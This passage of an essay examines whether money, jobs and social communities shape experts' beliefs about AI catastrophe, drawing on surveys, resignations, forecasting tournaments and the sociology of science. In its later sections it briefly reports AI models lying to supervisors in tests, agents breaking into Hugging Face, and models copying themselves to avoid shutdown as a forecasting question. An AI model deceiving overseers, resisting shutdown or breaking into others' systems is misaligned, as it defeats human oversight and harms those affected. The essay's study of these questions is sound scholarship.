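Public opinion made it risky for candidates to be seen as the industry's choice. Two-thirds of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler write in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* that both networks largely stopped directly supporting candidates in general elections. After the Bores race, Brockman backed out of giving Leading the Future another $25 million, amid objections from OpenAI's employees.

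Donors' choice of sides is better evidence of their motives than their success or failure. Anthropic and OpenAI sell similar products to similar customers, and both could easily afford to comply with safety rules. If strict rules benefit such companies by shutting out smaller rivals, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, should have been on Anthropic's side, and if loose rules benefit them, Anthropic should have joined him. Neither explanation accounts for both donations unless the companies or their leaders differ in some other way. Brockman and his wife gave their own money, so his donation may reflect his personal politics more than OpenAI's interests. Miller and colleagues say that the couple gave $50 million over the whole election cycle, mostly to Republican campaigns.

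Anthropic's gift of $40 million, half of the $80 million, was small relative to its revenue. At its August pace, the company took in that much in less than six hours. A company could afford such a gift out of sincere conviction, or for a modest commercial advantage or a better reputation.

### Differences between companies

Another difference may be how each company makes its money. Meta has long published the weights of some of its models, the numbers that let anyone run a copy, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI mostly sell access to models whose weights they keep private. Rules that require a developer to control who uses a model would be much harder on companies that give copies away. This fits the Edinburgh-style interest explanation of both Andreessen, whose firm backs many startups that build on published models, and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist in 2023. Business Insider's *AI's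 most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023) describes how LeCun attacked warnings of extinction in the dispute that followed Ng's remarks.

A company's dependence on selling models gives a less clear prediction. Meta earns its money from advertising and can survive a delayed model, while a delay directly reduces what Anthropic and OpenAI have to sell. Meta should therefore have been the most willing to slow down, but Zuckerberg was the one who thought it unnecessary. One could respond that companies that sell models gain more from rules against free ones, but that explanation relies on a different commercial interest.

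Plans for a stock market listing also give a company reasons both to play down risks and to disclose them. Kahn reported in August that Anthropic might list as soon as the autumn. A company about to sell shares wants investors to expect growth, so it has reason to avoid talk of pauses. But it must also tell investors about serious risks, and shareholders may sue if it hides them. Public warnings can therefore protect a company legally while worrying its customers.

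There are too few leading AI companies to separate the influence of commercial interests from that of the people in charge. Anthropic and Meta differ in their products, their income, whether the public can buy their shares, and who runs them. Anthropic and OpenAI are much more alike commercially, so the difference between their political donations suggests that the people in charge matter too.

### What leaders said before they had the interest

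Several people, including lawyers, usually write a company's statement, and it may not match what any of them believes. Looking at what the company's leaders said before they had a company to protect can help show what they believe.

In February 2015, ten months before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman wrote in a blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He ran a startup incubator at the time and did not have an AI company with rivals to hamper. Amodei worked at Google when he co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), five years before he co-founded Anthropic. The paper is weaker evidence because it deals mostly with practical accidents, such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase, and contains little about how likely a catastrophe is.

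Some AI researchers who are not worried about AI risk also stated their views years before today's chatbots were released. In 2015 Ng compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador published *Don't Fear the Terminator* in 2019, more than three years before Meta released its first Llama model. Ng and LeCun both had commercial interests at the time, since Ng worked for the Chinese search company Baidu and LeCun for Facebook. But LeCun's view cannot have begun as a defence of Llama, just as Altman's cannot have begun as a way to sell ChatGPT.

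A selection effect better explains where these beliefs and positions came from. People who expected AI to become extremely powerful, and therefore dangerous, had an unusually strong reason to start companies to build it. Commercial interests could still have influenced what they later thought, particularly about whether their own company should continue. Someone can sincerely believe both that AI might kill everyone and that the world is safer if he builds it first. The second belief is worth a great deal of money to him, and we can't tell from Altman's 2015 post whether Altman would still hold it without OpenAI.

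## Jobs, equity and expertise among AI researchers

Only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI, too few for a broad comparison, but tens of thousands of people publish research on it. A survey can therefore compare many researchers in different jobs. If researchers' positions affect their beliefs about AI risk, those who make AI more capable for a living should be less worried than those who study its dangers.

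### The 1,580 researchers

The largest recent survey is AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, the fourth in a series that began in 2016. According to Portfolio's Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the organisers sent 19,874 invitations in December 2024 to people who had published in 2023 at six leading conferences and journals. About one in ten replied, and 1,580 remained after the organisers removed those invited by mistake. The results were published in September 2026, 21 months after the survey.

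They asked how likely it was that advances in AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". That wording is from the previous round, as quoted in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The average answer was 18.3 per cent and the median 10 per cent, up from 16.2 and 5 per cent in 2023. According to the quartiles in Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, about a quarter of respondents put the chance at 1 per cent or less, and about a quarter put it at 25 per cent or more. The exact wording seems to make only a modest difference. In 2023 the organisers put the question in four ways, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, and the median was 5 per cent for three of them and 10 per cent for the other.

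Few people who publish at these conferences work on AI safety, so concern about catastrophe extends beyond people whose salaries depend on it. Researchers who study misinformation also have a professional interest in thinking it important, but most respondents did not study it, and 83 per cent thought the spread of false information over the next thirty years deserved substantial or extreme concern, against 46 per cent for powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Portfolio also mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3 per cent of whom named existential risk as their main concern, though someone can give catastrophe a one-in-ten chance and still worry more about something else.

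The low response rate makes all these figures uncertain. Suppose 30 per cent of the people invited were very worried, and 15 per cent of them replied, while only 8 per cent of the others did. The overall response rate would be about 10 per cent, but 45 per cent of the respondents would be very worried. Self-selection can have a much larger effect. When the organisers of a Harvard event on AI existential risk asked their audience a similar question beforehand, the average answer was 50.5 per cent.

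The organisers also think the survey under-represents staff of the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences the sample came from. The survey therefore provides its weakest evidence about the people with the most money at stake.

Even answers from every employer could be misread, because forecasts also differed by region. In the 2016 round, respondents from Asia thought machines had an even chance of outperforming people at every task within about 30 years, while those from North America put it at about 74 years. An analyst comparing engineers at a Chinese company with professors at an American university could easily mistake that difference for an effect of their jobs.

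More recent surveys are smaller. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. About 30 per cent thought it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another third thought it somewhat plausible. Nearly 40 per cent wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026), which appears to describe the same survey, reports that more than half wanted to slow or stop it. Comparing employers would leave very few of the 103 researchers in each group.

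### Safety, academic and industry researchers

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) did compare people by job. He emailed a survey to 1,090 people, mostly authors of NeurIPS conference papers, and 111 took part. They rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). He defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better than the best human scientists at scientific and technical research. These are the average answers to seven of the statements.

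| Statement, shortened | Safety | Academic | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
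| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Safety researchers were much less inclined than the others to think that people overstate the risks. Academics and people in industry differed only slightly, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The groups were tiny. Every average for safety researchers is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered, and the industry averages fit a group of fourteen.

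Most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship in Cambridge that also paid for the survey. Their answers may reflect a selection effect, as with grant recipients, because people seldom apply for an AI safety fellowship unless they already think the subject matters.

Two of the answers do not fit a simple interest explanation. If companies' need for speed shaped their employees' opinions, people in industry should have been the most likely to say that safety work wastes time, but they were the least likely. Their skills also lie in existing methods, so they would benefit if those methods could produce AGI, yet they doubted this at least as much as the academics did. Safety researchers were the most confident that existing methods could produce AGI. That belief makes their work more urgent, so it fits their interests, but it is also a good reason to go into safety research in the first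 place.

Field favours a different explanation, that many experts are calm because they don't know the arguments. Only 21 per cent of his respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek certain things, such as their own survival. People who knew the term better were less likely to say that the risks are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so differences in familiarity account for about 5 per cent of the variation in answers. The causation could also run the other way, since people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it.

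His study partly tested this. He randomly gave each participant one of four short texts, three warning about technology and one an ordinary news article about AI, then asked for their opinions again. Opinions hardly changed, and he found no clear difference between the texts. A few minutes' reading is a weak substitute for years in a field, but if unfamiliarity were the main obstacle, one might expect a good summary of the argument to have more effect.

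A later set of interviews is better for comparing researchers at the leading companies with those at universities. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, and nine were academics. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But the academics were more sceptical that AI systems would start improving themselves at an explosive rate.

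Professional interest could explain this, because an engineer at a leading company would like to think that the company's work will change the world. Access to information could also explain it, because the engineer may have used models that the public has not seen. Or people who expect explosive progress may go to work where they think it will happen. Seniority might matter too, since five of the nine academics were PhD students, while everyone from the companies was a research scientist. The 25 participants may not be typical of either kind of workplace, because the interviewers found ten of them through personal contacts and recommendations.

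The interviews also show why "industry" is a poor category for this purpose. Someone who builds a recommendation system for a shop and someone who trains the largest models at OpenAI both work in industry, but they differ in their skills, the shares they own and the evidence they can access.

### What each specialism has to gain

On Pickering's model of expertise as an investment, researchers have interests in their specialisms as well as in their employers. Researchers who improve AI's capabilities gain if people think that more capable systems are valuable and that any faults can be fixed. Safety researchers gain if people think the systems could escape control. Those who study present harms, such as biased decisions or misinformation, gain if people think those harms deserve the attention now. Each group would get more posts, grants and students if everybody agreed that its problem was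 the most important.

Professional interest should favour the belief that the danger is serious and that research can reduce it, since safety research would be pointless if catastrophe were impossible, or certain whatever anyone did. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind seems to hold both beliefs. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, he puts the chance of human extinction at 10 per cent or more, and says he would leave if he did not think his work directly reduced the risk. These beliefs suit his professional interest, but someone sincerely worried about the risk would say the same about a job worth keeping.

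Some skills also transfer more easily than others. Someone who knows how to train a language model can do it for a safety team as well as for a product team, and may lose little if people come to see AI as dangerous. A sociologist who studies how welfare offices use algorithms can't so easily switch to testing whether a model would deceive its makers. If professional interests shape beliefs about AI risk, the strongest resistance to the idea of AI catastrophe should come from people with skills like the sociologist's, whose work would get less attention and who couldn't easily move into the work that got more.

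The interest model should also apply to technical judgements, as it did in Pickering's account of the charmed quark. If an AI model lies to its supervisors in three tests out of a hundred, a capabilities researcher may treat this as a fault that better training will remove, and a safety researcher may treat it as an early sign of a general tendency. A researcher on present harms may reply that the experimenters' instructions invited the lie. All three readings are reasonable. Researchers disagree in similar ways about whether a trend in test scores will continue and whether success on a test predicts success in ordinary use.

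The surveys contain only hints about such judgements. The question about self-preservation is the most technical in the table, and the groups answered it similarly, though safety researchers should have had the most to gain from agreeing. The groups differed widely over whether people can always turn AI systems off. One could test researchers' judgement by showing them two reports with exactly the same method and asking how good the method is. In one report the model lies three times in a hundred, and in the other it never lies. If capabilities researchers found more faults in the first report and safety researchers in the second, something other than the method would be affecting their judgement. That might still be their existing opinions rather than their interests, so it would help to retest people who later change fields.

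### People who gave up money

An interest explanation based on money should be a poor fit for people whose warnings put their own money at risk. Daniel Kokotajlo worked on AI governance at OpenAI from 2022 and resigned in 2024, saying he had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused. He told the *New York Times* that his shares were worth about $1.7 million, the great majority of what he owned. After the news site Vox exposed the agreements, OpenAI said it would not take anyone's shares, so he kept his. He could not have counted on that when he refused.

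In a more recent case, Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that it and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "gambling with our lives". He had spent three years at the two companies working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that he gave up his Anthropic equity to leave. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* explains that employees had to stay six months before any shares vested. Coxon left after four, though staying silent for two more months would have been worth a good deal to him. He still owned shares in OpenAI when he criticized it.

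These cases are good evidence that the two men meant what they said. They also show that a large financial interest in staying calm about AI risk does not always keep a person calm. But neither case shows where the belief came from. Kokotajlo had worked on AI risk for non-profit organisations before he joined OpenAI, so his worry predated the job. Coxon's case is in some ways more interesting, because his skills were in making models more capable, so his professional interest as well as his shares gave him a reason to stay calm.

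Researchers who stay at a lab can hold the same belief as those who quit. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan. Hubinger kept his job, so his financial position differed from Coxon's, although they had similar opinions of the danger. Money may have influenced what they did about the danger more than whether they believed in it.

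It may also affect what people say. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces a post in which Coxon claimed that executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press to "sound sensible" but express fear in private. If he is right, anyone who studies only public statements will underestimate how worried company staff are. Interviewers from Palisade Research, a non-profit, raised the opposite suspicion, that warnings about AI risk are marketing. In response, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind invited viewers to be suspicious of her, since a company that builds AI pays her. Palisade says its interviewees are not a representative sample, because it found them through its own contacts and safety teams are over-represented.

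In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They risked much less than Coxon or Kokotajlo, because they kept their salaries and shares and were partly protected by their numbers. Their employer might not lose ground if every company slowed down together. The letter shows that concern about the pace extends well beyond a few people who resigned. It also came before Amodei's September essay, so the signatories were not simply repeating it. But the number is hard to interpret without knowing how many people saw the letter and declined to sign. It would be useful to know whether employees with the most unvested shares signed less often than colleagues on the same teams.

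### Reputation and conscience

A defender of interest explanations can answer that these people had other interests, and perhaps traded money for reputation. Coxon's resignation post drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, and Kokotajlo became one of the best-known forecasters of AI after he left OpenAI.

Reputation is a real interest, and people do give up money for it. But the defender has to say whose approval the person wanted and show that they could have expected to get it. Coxon could hardly have known that his post would reach so many people. He might have expected approval from colleagues who shared his fears, which would be a more plausible motive, and his earlier messages might confirm it. The defender also has to explain why reputation outweighed money for him when most of his colleagues stayed.

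If Coxon resigned because he thought it wrong to help build something that might kill everyone, he must already have believed that it might. His conscience would then explain his resignation but not his belief about AI risk, so it doesn't belong among the interests offered to explain that belief.

The theory becomes untestable, as it did with Pearson and Pearl, when the analyst will accept any interest after seeing what someone believes and does. The analyst can then say that an employee who is calm about AI risk and stays is protecting her shares, that a worried one who leaves wants fame, and that a worried one who stays wants to keep her influence.

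The date on which an employee's shares vest depends mainly on when they joined and has nothing to do with new evidence about AI, so it can be used to test interest explanations. If money keeps employees quiet, resignations and public warnings should become more common just after people's shares vest. Free Press Journal reports that earlier researchers who left over safety, especially at Google, had usually stayed for years and left with vested shares. This fits the prediction, although people who stay for years also have more time to become worried. If money also affects belief, answers to an anonymous survey should shift around the same dates. If public warnings changed but survey answers did not, that would mean that shares affect what employees say but not what they think.

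### MacKenzie's certainty trough

MacKenzie offered another way to connect position with belief in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), his history of nuclear missile guidance systems. He interviewed many of their designers, and noticed that confidence in a missile's accuracy was highest at a middle distance from the work, among people who were committed to the missiles but did not produce the accuracy figures, such as programme managers. The designers had some doubts because they knew which assumptions had gone into the figures. The most doubtful were outsiders who opposed the missiles or favoured a rival such as the bomber. Some critics pointed out that the United States tested its missiles across the Pacific but in a war would have to fire them over the Arctic, where the errors might be different.

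MacKenzie drew uncertainty as a curve that starts fairly high among the makers, dips among the committed users, which he called the certainty trough, and peaks among the opponents. Interests can help explain the trough, since a programme manager benefits when people are confident in the technology, while doubts about it help someone advocating a bomber. Differences in knowledge can also help explain it, because the manager has never had to see how the designers arrived at their figures.

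The trough is hard to apply to AI because confidence in a missile meant confidence that it would hit its target, whereas people can be confident that AI will be powerful without being confident that anyone can control it. Coxon is alarmed because he expects AI to work so well. If the trough did apply, researchers at the leading companies would be the makers, businesses whose plans depend on AI would be the committed users, and AI's critics would be the outsiders. The worried employees would then resemble the guidance engineers, who knew too much to be certain.

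Beliefs about whether AI will be powerful fit the certainty trough poorly. In the interviews by Field and colleagues, people at the leading companies found explosive progress more believable than academics did. This fits the trough only if the academics count as opponents, which would be a strange way to classify them because some of them build AI systems themselves.

Portfolio cites a 2025 Pew survey in which 56 per cent of AI experts, but only 17 per cent of American adults, expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years. This resembles the far side of the trough, where outsiders have less confidence than makers. But most American adults are not committed opponents of AI, and many use it. None of these surveys reports committed users separately, so the data can't show whether there is a dip at all.

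Safety researchers are also hard to classify. They work directly on the systems, as makers do, but Field's seven safety researchers were as doubtful about controlling those systems as one would expect opponents to be.

The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen met a similar problem when she applied the trough to climate models in 2005. Many of the scientists she studied both built and used the models, so she could not place them at one point on the curve. She also found that the people who built a model were sometimes worse at seeing its faults than scientists who compared its results with weather observations. For AI, a fair test would put one narrow question about a particular system to its developers, to managers who have already bought it and to its critics. The question might be how often the system will exceed its instructions during a day of unsupervised work. Researchers could then compare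 the answers with the system's actual record to see which group had been too confident.

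## Communities and shared beliefs about AI risk

The people who build, buy and criticise AI systems have different jobs, read different things and have different friends. An engineer at an AI company and a policy adviser in Washington may belong to the same online forum even if they have no employer or donor in common. A sociologist who thinks they are both worrying about the wrong thing has her own social circle. Belonging to such a group could sustain a belief about AI risk even where money does not explain it.

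### What a student gets from joining

*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) begins with an imaginary computer science student who cares about the ethics of the technology she is learning to build. She joins a student group, reads *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI, and follows forums about the future of humanity. Later she takes a job building language models and, in her spare time, reads safety papers from the same forums.

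By then several things may be keeping her worried. Other members respect her for taking the danger seriously. If she decided that it was slight, she might lose friends, and perhaps the people who would recommend her for her next job. The respect and the friendships give her an interest in holding the belief. But she has also read the same books as everyone around her, and that shared information could convince her even if nobody cared what she thought.

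Shared standards of argument are harder to classify. A group may teach its members to trust a long chain of reasoning about machines that nobody has built, or to put a percentage on an unprecedented event. Following these standards is mostly habit, like saying "10" after 2, 4, 6, 8, but someone who has built a career on that kind of reasoning has a professional interest in it.

LessWrong, a forum that has hosted much of the argument about AI risk, mixes all of these. According to *From paperclips to bombs*, moderators check every newcomer's first contribution, readers vote posts up or down, and some users' votes count for more than others'. The resulting score, called karma, makes status visible, so members have a reason to write what influential readers like. Karma rewards a standard of argument if those readers value careful reasoning whatever its conclusion, but it rewards a belief if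 they prefer alarming conclusions. Researchers could test which is true by asking those readers to rate anonymous posts of similar quality that reach opposite conclusions.

Many people read such forums for years without posting or meeting anyone, so they get the information but not the status or the friends. If they are as worried as the prominent members, that would suggest the reading convinced them. A difference would be harder to interpret, because the people who become prominent may have been more worried from the start.

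### How Ahmed and colleagues studied AI safety

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which Ahmed and her co-authors describe as an ethnography, examines how social, intellectual and organisational practices build and maintain what they call the AI safety epistemic community, a group with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. They studied web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They argue that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other in this community. For example, a prize for essays on AI risk can produce new arguments and recruit the people who write them.

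The project began in 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried was funding the field. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in an interview in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that she wanted to understand how outsiders came into contact with such a close group. Some computer science professors had used its grants to buy themselves out of a term's teaching and had not asked what the donors believed. She also kept meeting people in effective altruism clothing who said they didn't agree with all the ideas but really liked the community.

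Those people are hard to explain if membership alone produces the beliefs, because they had friends in the community without holding all of its beliefs. They also show that the company can be attractive in itself, so some members may join for it and come to believe later.

The study shows how a community passes on its ideas, but not how much less worried any member would be without the community. Physicists also recruit students, circulate papers and award prizes. The study states that it does not explore parallel communities, such as AI ethics, in depth, so readers cannot tell whether safety researchers depend on their community more than other people do on theirs.

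*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of interviews with safety researchers, found more disagreement among them than an outsider might expect. The interviewer asked them to answer from their own view of the world and not defer to others, which suggests that deference is common enough to need guarding against. Deferring to a better-informed colleague is often sensible, but if ten people all defer to the same colleague, their agreement provides little more evidence than that colleague's opinion alone.

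The field also developed partly outside universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that this let researchers escape some of academia's burdens but perhaps also lose some of its strengths. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes that anyone making a major safety claim should commission at least one independent, hostile replication. That would help with the problem whatever its cause, because a hostile checker would not share the original researchers' friends or habits.

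### TESCREAL and eugenics

In "The TESCREAL Bundle", Gebru and Torres look much further back for the origins of these beliefs. Their paper appeared in the same special issue of the journal *First Monday* as Ahmed's, on AI and power. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Some of these movements hope that technology will transform or replace humans, and others try to improve how people reason and do good, often with the distant future in mind. Gebru and Torres argue that the outlook behind the pursuit of artificial general intelligence is rooted in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They say that the eugenicists' racism, ableism and other attitudes remain widespread among the people trying to build it, and that these people use the language of safety to evade accountability.

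Torres, who spent ten years in the movement and worked on AI safety, told Hendrix that the profit motive is at most half of the explanation for the leading AI companies. Torres said that two of DeepMind's founders belonged to the movement before they started the company, and that without these ideologies people would almost certainly not be talking about general AI. Torres added that many employees of these companies reject the ideas or don't know of them.

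Gebru and Torres's argument starts from eugenics, as MacKenzie's argument about Pearson does. But MacKenzie was explaining a particular technical choice, Pearson's coefficient, and could show how it served Pearson's research, whereas Gebru and Torres explain a goal and a moral outlook. Their genealogy, even if it is entirely correct, doesn't explain why one researcher treats deceptive output from a model as a warning and another treats it as a bug.

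People with the same genealogy also hold opposite beliefs. Torres says that people in the movement expect superintelligence to bring either utopia or, if its values are wrong, the death of everyone. Torres describes both Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects disaster, and Sam Altman, who is building the technology, as products of the movement, so their shared background cannot explain why they disagree.

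The nearest thing to a technical link is a definition of intelligence. In 2023, Microsoft researchers who reported "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4 took their definition from a 1994 statement signed by 52 psychologists, published during the quarrel over *The Bell Curve*, a book about IQ, class and race. Showing that this is a case like Pearson's would require evidence that the definition changed what the researchers tested or how they read the results. The definition includes reasoning, planning and learning quickly, which they would probably have tested anyway.

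*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* proposes that effective altruism helped lead researchers to treat alignment as a formal property that they could verify with benchmarks and deliberate attacks on a model. This is closer to MacKenzie's kind of claim because it links a movement to technical practice. But computer scientists with no interest in effective altruism also favor benchmarks, so testing the claim would require comparing the two groups.

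"The TESCREAL Bundle" also makes a serious engineering argument that does not depend on the history of eugenics. As Jaiswal (2025) summarises it in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, the problem with general AI is that its applications are undefined. The paper urges researchers to build systems for defined tasks, for which they can develop safety protocols. An engineer can test a bridge because she knows roughly what will cross it, but nobody can list all the uses of a machine meant to do anything.

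Some of the paper's critics are themselves transhumanists. James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, who defend a left-wing transhumanism, complained in 2023 that the idea of a single bundle lumps together people with opposed politics and works rather like a conspiracy theory. Jacob Metcalf, who co-edited the special issue, told Hendrix that earlier reviewers had found some of its papers too negative about the community or too ready to generalise about people. He thought the norms of computing research discouraged people from talking openly about power. He may be right, but he is attributing the reviewers' opinion to the norms of their field, and they could reply that the papers did generalise too much.

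### Forecasters who argued for months

Communities that disagree about AI risk may still disagree after long discussion. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament that brought together 89 specialists and 80 superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting competitions. The AI specialists' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3 per cent, against 0.38 per cent for the superforecasters. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion, with incentives to share good arguments, barely changed either group's views.

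They suspect that people look for confirming evidence when nobody will be able to check their forecasts for decades. The most worried participants made extreme long-run forecasts but not extreme short-run ones, and they overestimated how worried other people were. Someone who talks mainly to worried people could easily overestimate this without having anything to gain by it.

The Forecasting Research Institute then ran a smaller, more intensive study, "Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk", in April and May 2023. It recruited eleven sceptics and eleven concerned people, who spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives these figures and uses "existential catastrophe" to mean roughly extinction or the collapse of civilisation.

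| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 9 superforecasters, 2 domain experts | 11 domain experts |
| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Median chance of AI existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Median chance of powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Median chance of severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
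| Median date when AI displaces humans as the main force in the world | 2450 | 2045 |

The concerned group's estimate began at 250 times the sceptics' and finished at about 167 times. Many participants did not attribute even this small change to the arguments they had heard. Members of each side could summarise the other's case well, so a lack of effort or understanding doesn't seem to explain why the change was so small.

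The sceptics and the concerned also agreed that powerful AI was coming. They disagreed about how soon it would go far beyond human abilities, how often AI systems would develop goals that threatened people, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The sceptics reasoned from how slowly the world usually changes, while the concerned reasoned from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents when humans arrived.

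The participants also looked for questions whose answers would change their minds, most of them due to be settled by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, which tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that a model could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Even that would close only about 5 per cent of the gap on average. The sceptics said they would respond more to real demonstrations than to theory. The break-ins by OpenAI's agents in 2026 are closer to such a demonstration than anything available in 2023, so asking the same 22 people again would be worthwhile.

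Another informative question was whether a participant's own peers would change their minds. This is the study's best evidence that groups matter, but it fits both kinds of explanation. When a careful colleague changes her mind, it gives others a reason to reconsider and also makes it less embarrassing for them to change theirs. If embarrassment matters, people should be moved more by learning that friends changed their minds than by learning that equally able strangers did.

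The study's design can't separate the effects of community from those of temperament or training. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and others in effective altruism had recommended the concerned participants, while most of the sceptics were superforecasters. The two sides therefore differed in their friends, methods and beliefs before they met.

Those concerned about AI risk also took long theoretical arguments more seriously than the others did, perhaps because they had learned this standard from their community. But one reader of the institute's summary pointed out that anyone predicting a break with the past needs a long argument, while someone who expects continuity can cite the record. In that case, the belief would explain the style of argument rather than the other way round.

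Another reader thought the stakes were lopsided, because AI safety people may be among the most important people in history if they are right, whereas superforecasters lose little by raising their estimate from one in a thousand to 2 or 3 per cent. The reader is right that AI safety people have a strong interest, but underestimates the superforecasters' interest. Superforecasters made their names partly by distrusting dramatic predictions, so they have a professional interest in that habit, much as Pearson had in correlation.

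The failure to converge also occurs outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars from other fields who had run joint studies with their opponents whether anybody's beliefs had shifted. About 34 per cent said yes, 24 per cent said no and 41 per cent said it was complicated.

According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a September 2025 follow-up on some of the tournament's shorter-range questions found that both groups had badly underestimated near-term progress. The superforecasters had given a probability of only 9.7 per cent to benchmark results that AI systems went on to achieve. The specialists also guessed too low. If their circle's enthusiasm had inflated their expectations, they should have guessed too high, at least about the next few years. These results don't settle who is right about 2100, because a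 system can do well on a test without threatening anybody.

80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that grew out of effective altruism, also shared the sceptics' forecasts with its followers in its newsletter *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024). So the community does circulate evidence against its own views, though the newsletter highlighted that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe within a thousand years.

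### Scheming and the language of apes

Communities disagree about experiments as well as forecasts for 2100. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute compared research on whether AI systems scheme with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that a system's makers did not intend.

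The best-known story from that period concerns Washoe, a chimpanzee who had learned some signs and who signed "water" and "bird" when she saw a swan. Admirers thought she had invented a name for it, while doubters said she might have been naming the water and then the bird. Like the physicists in Illinois, Herbert Terrace reported a result he had good reason not to want. He had hoped to show that his own chimpanzee, Nim, could form sentences, but after reviewing the videotapes he concluded that Nim was mostly copying his teachers' signs to get what he wanted.

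Summerfield and colleagues think the ape researchers attributed human traits to the animals too readily, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory, and they urge scheming researchers to avoid these mistakes. A transcript in which a model lies to its supervisors is a little like the story of the swan. Before drawing a conclusion from it, a reader would want to know how many other runs produced no lie, whether the instructions encouraged the lie, and whether the model makes equally false statements when it has nothing to gain. Anyone can check these points without knowing who ran the experiment or why.

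The paper also observes that a small, overlapping set of authors, many of whom already expected AI to become dangerous, wrote much of this work, and it warns of motivated reasoning and groupthink. This is a claim about what caused the researchers' conclusions, and it needs its own evidence. If it is right, outsiders who read the same transcripts without knowing which model or laboratory produced them should find less scheming than insiders do. A missing control condition is a flaw regardless of the authors' social ties.

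Researchers who study AI scheming can reasonably answer the complaint that they rely on anecdotes, because one well-documented case is enough to show that a system can deceive. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a sociological study presented in August 2026, lists "existence proofs" and stress tests among the kinds of experiment that make speculative risks tangible. The complaint has more force against claims about how often models deceive in ordinary use, or claims that they deceive to protect a goal of their own.

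Since 2025, OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face. Anyone could see without a theory of scheming that this put another company's computers at risk. A theory would still help in deciding whether the agents wanted anything for themselves or were pursuing an assigned task too thoroughly.

Summerfield and his co-authors have professional interests too. He is a cognitive neuroscientist, and if the study of scheming needs better controls and a theory of mental states, it needs people with his training. That isn't an argument against their advice, just as friendships among the researchers who study scheming aren't an argument that models don't scheme.

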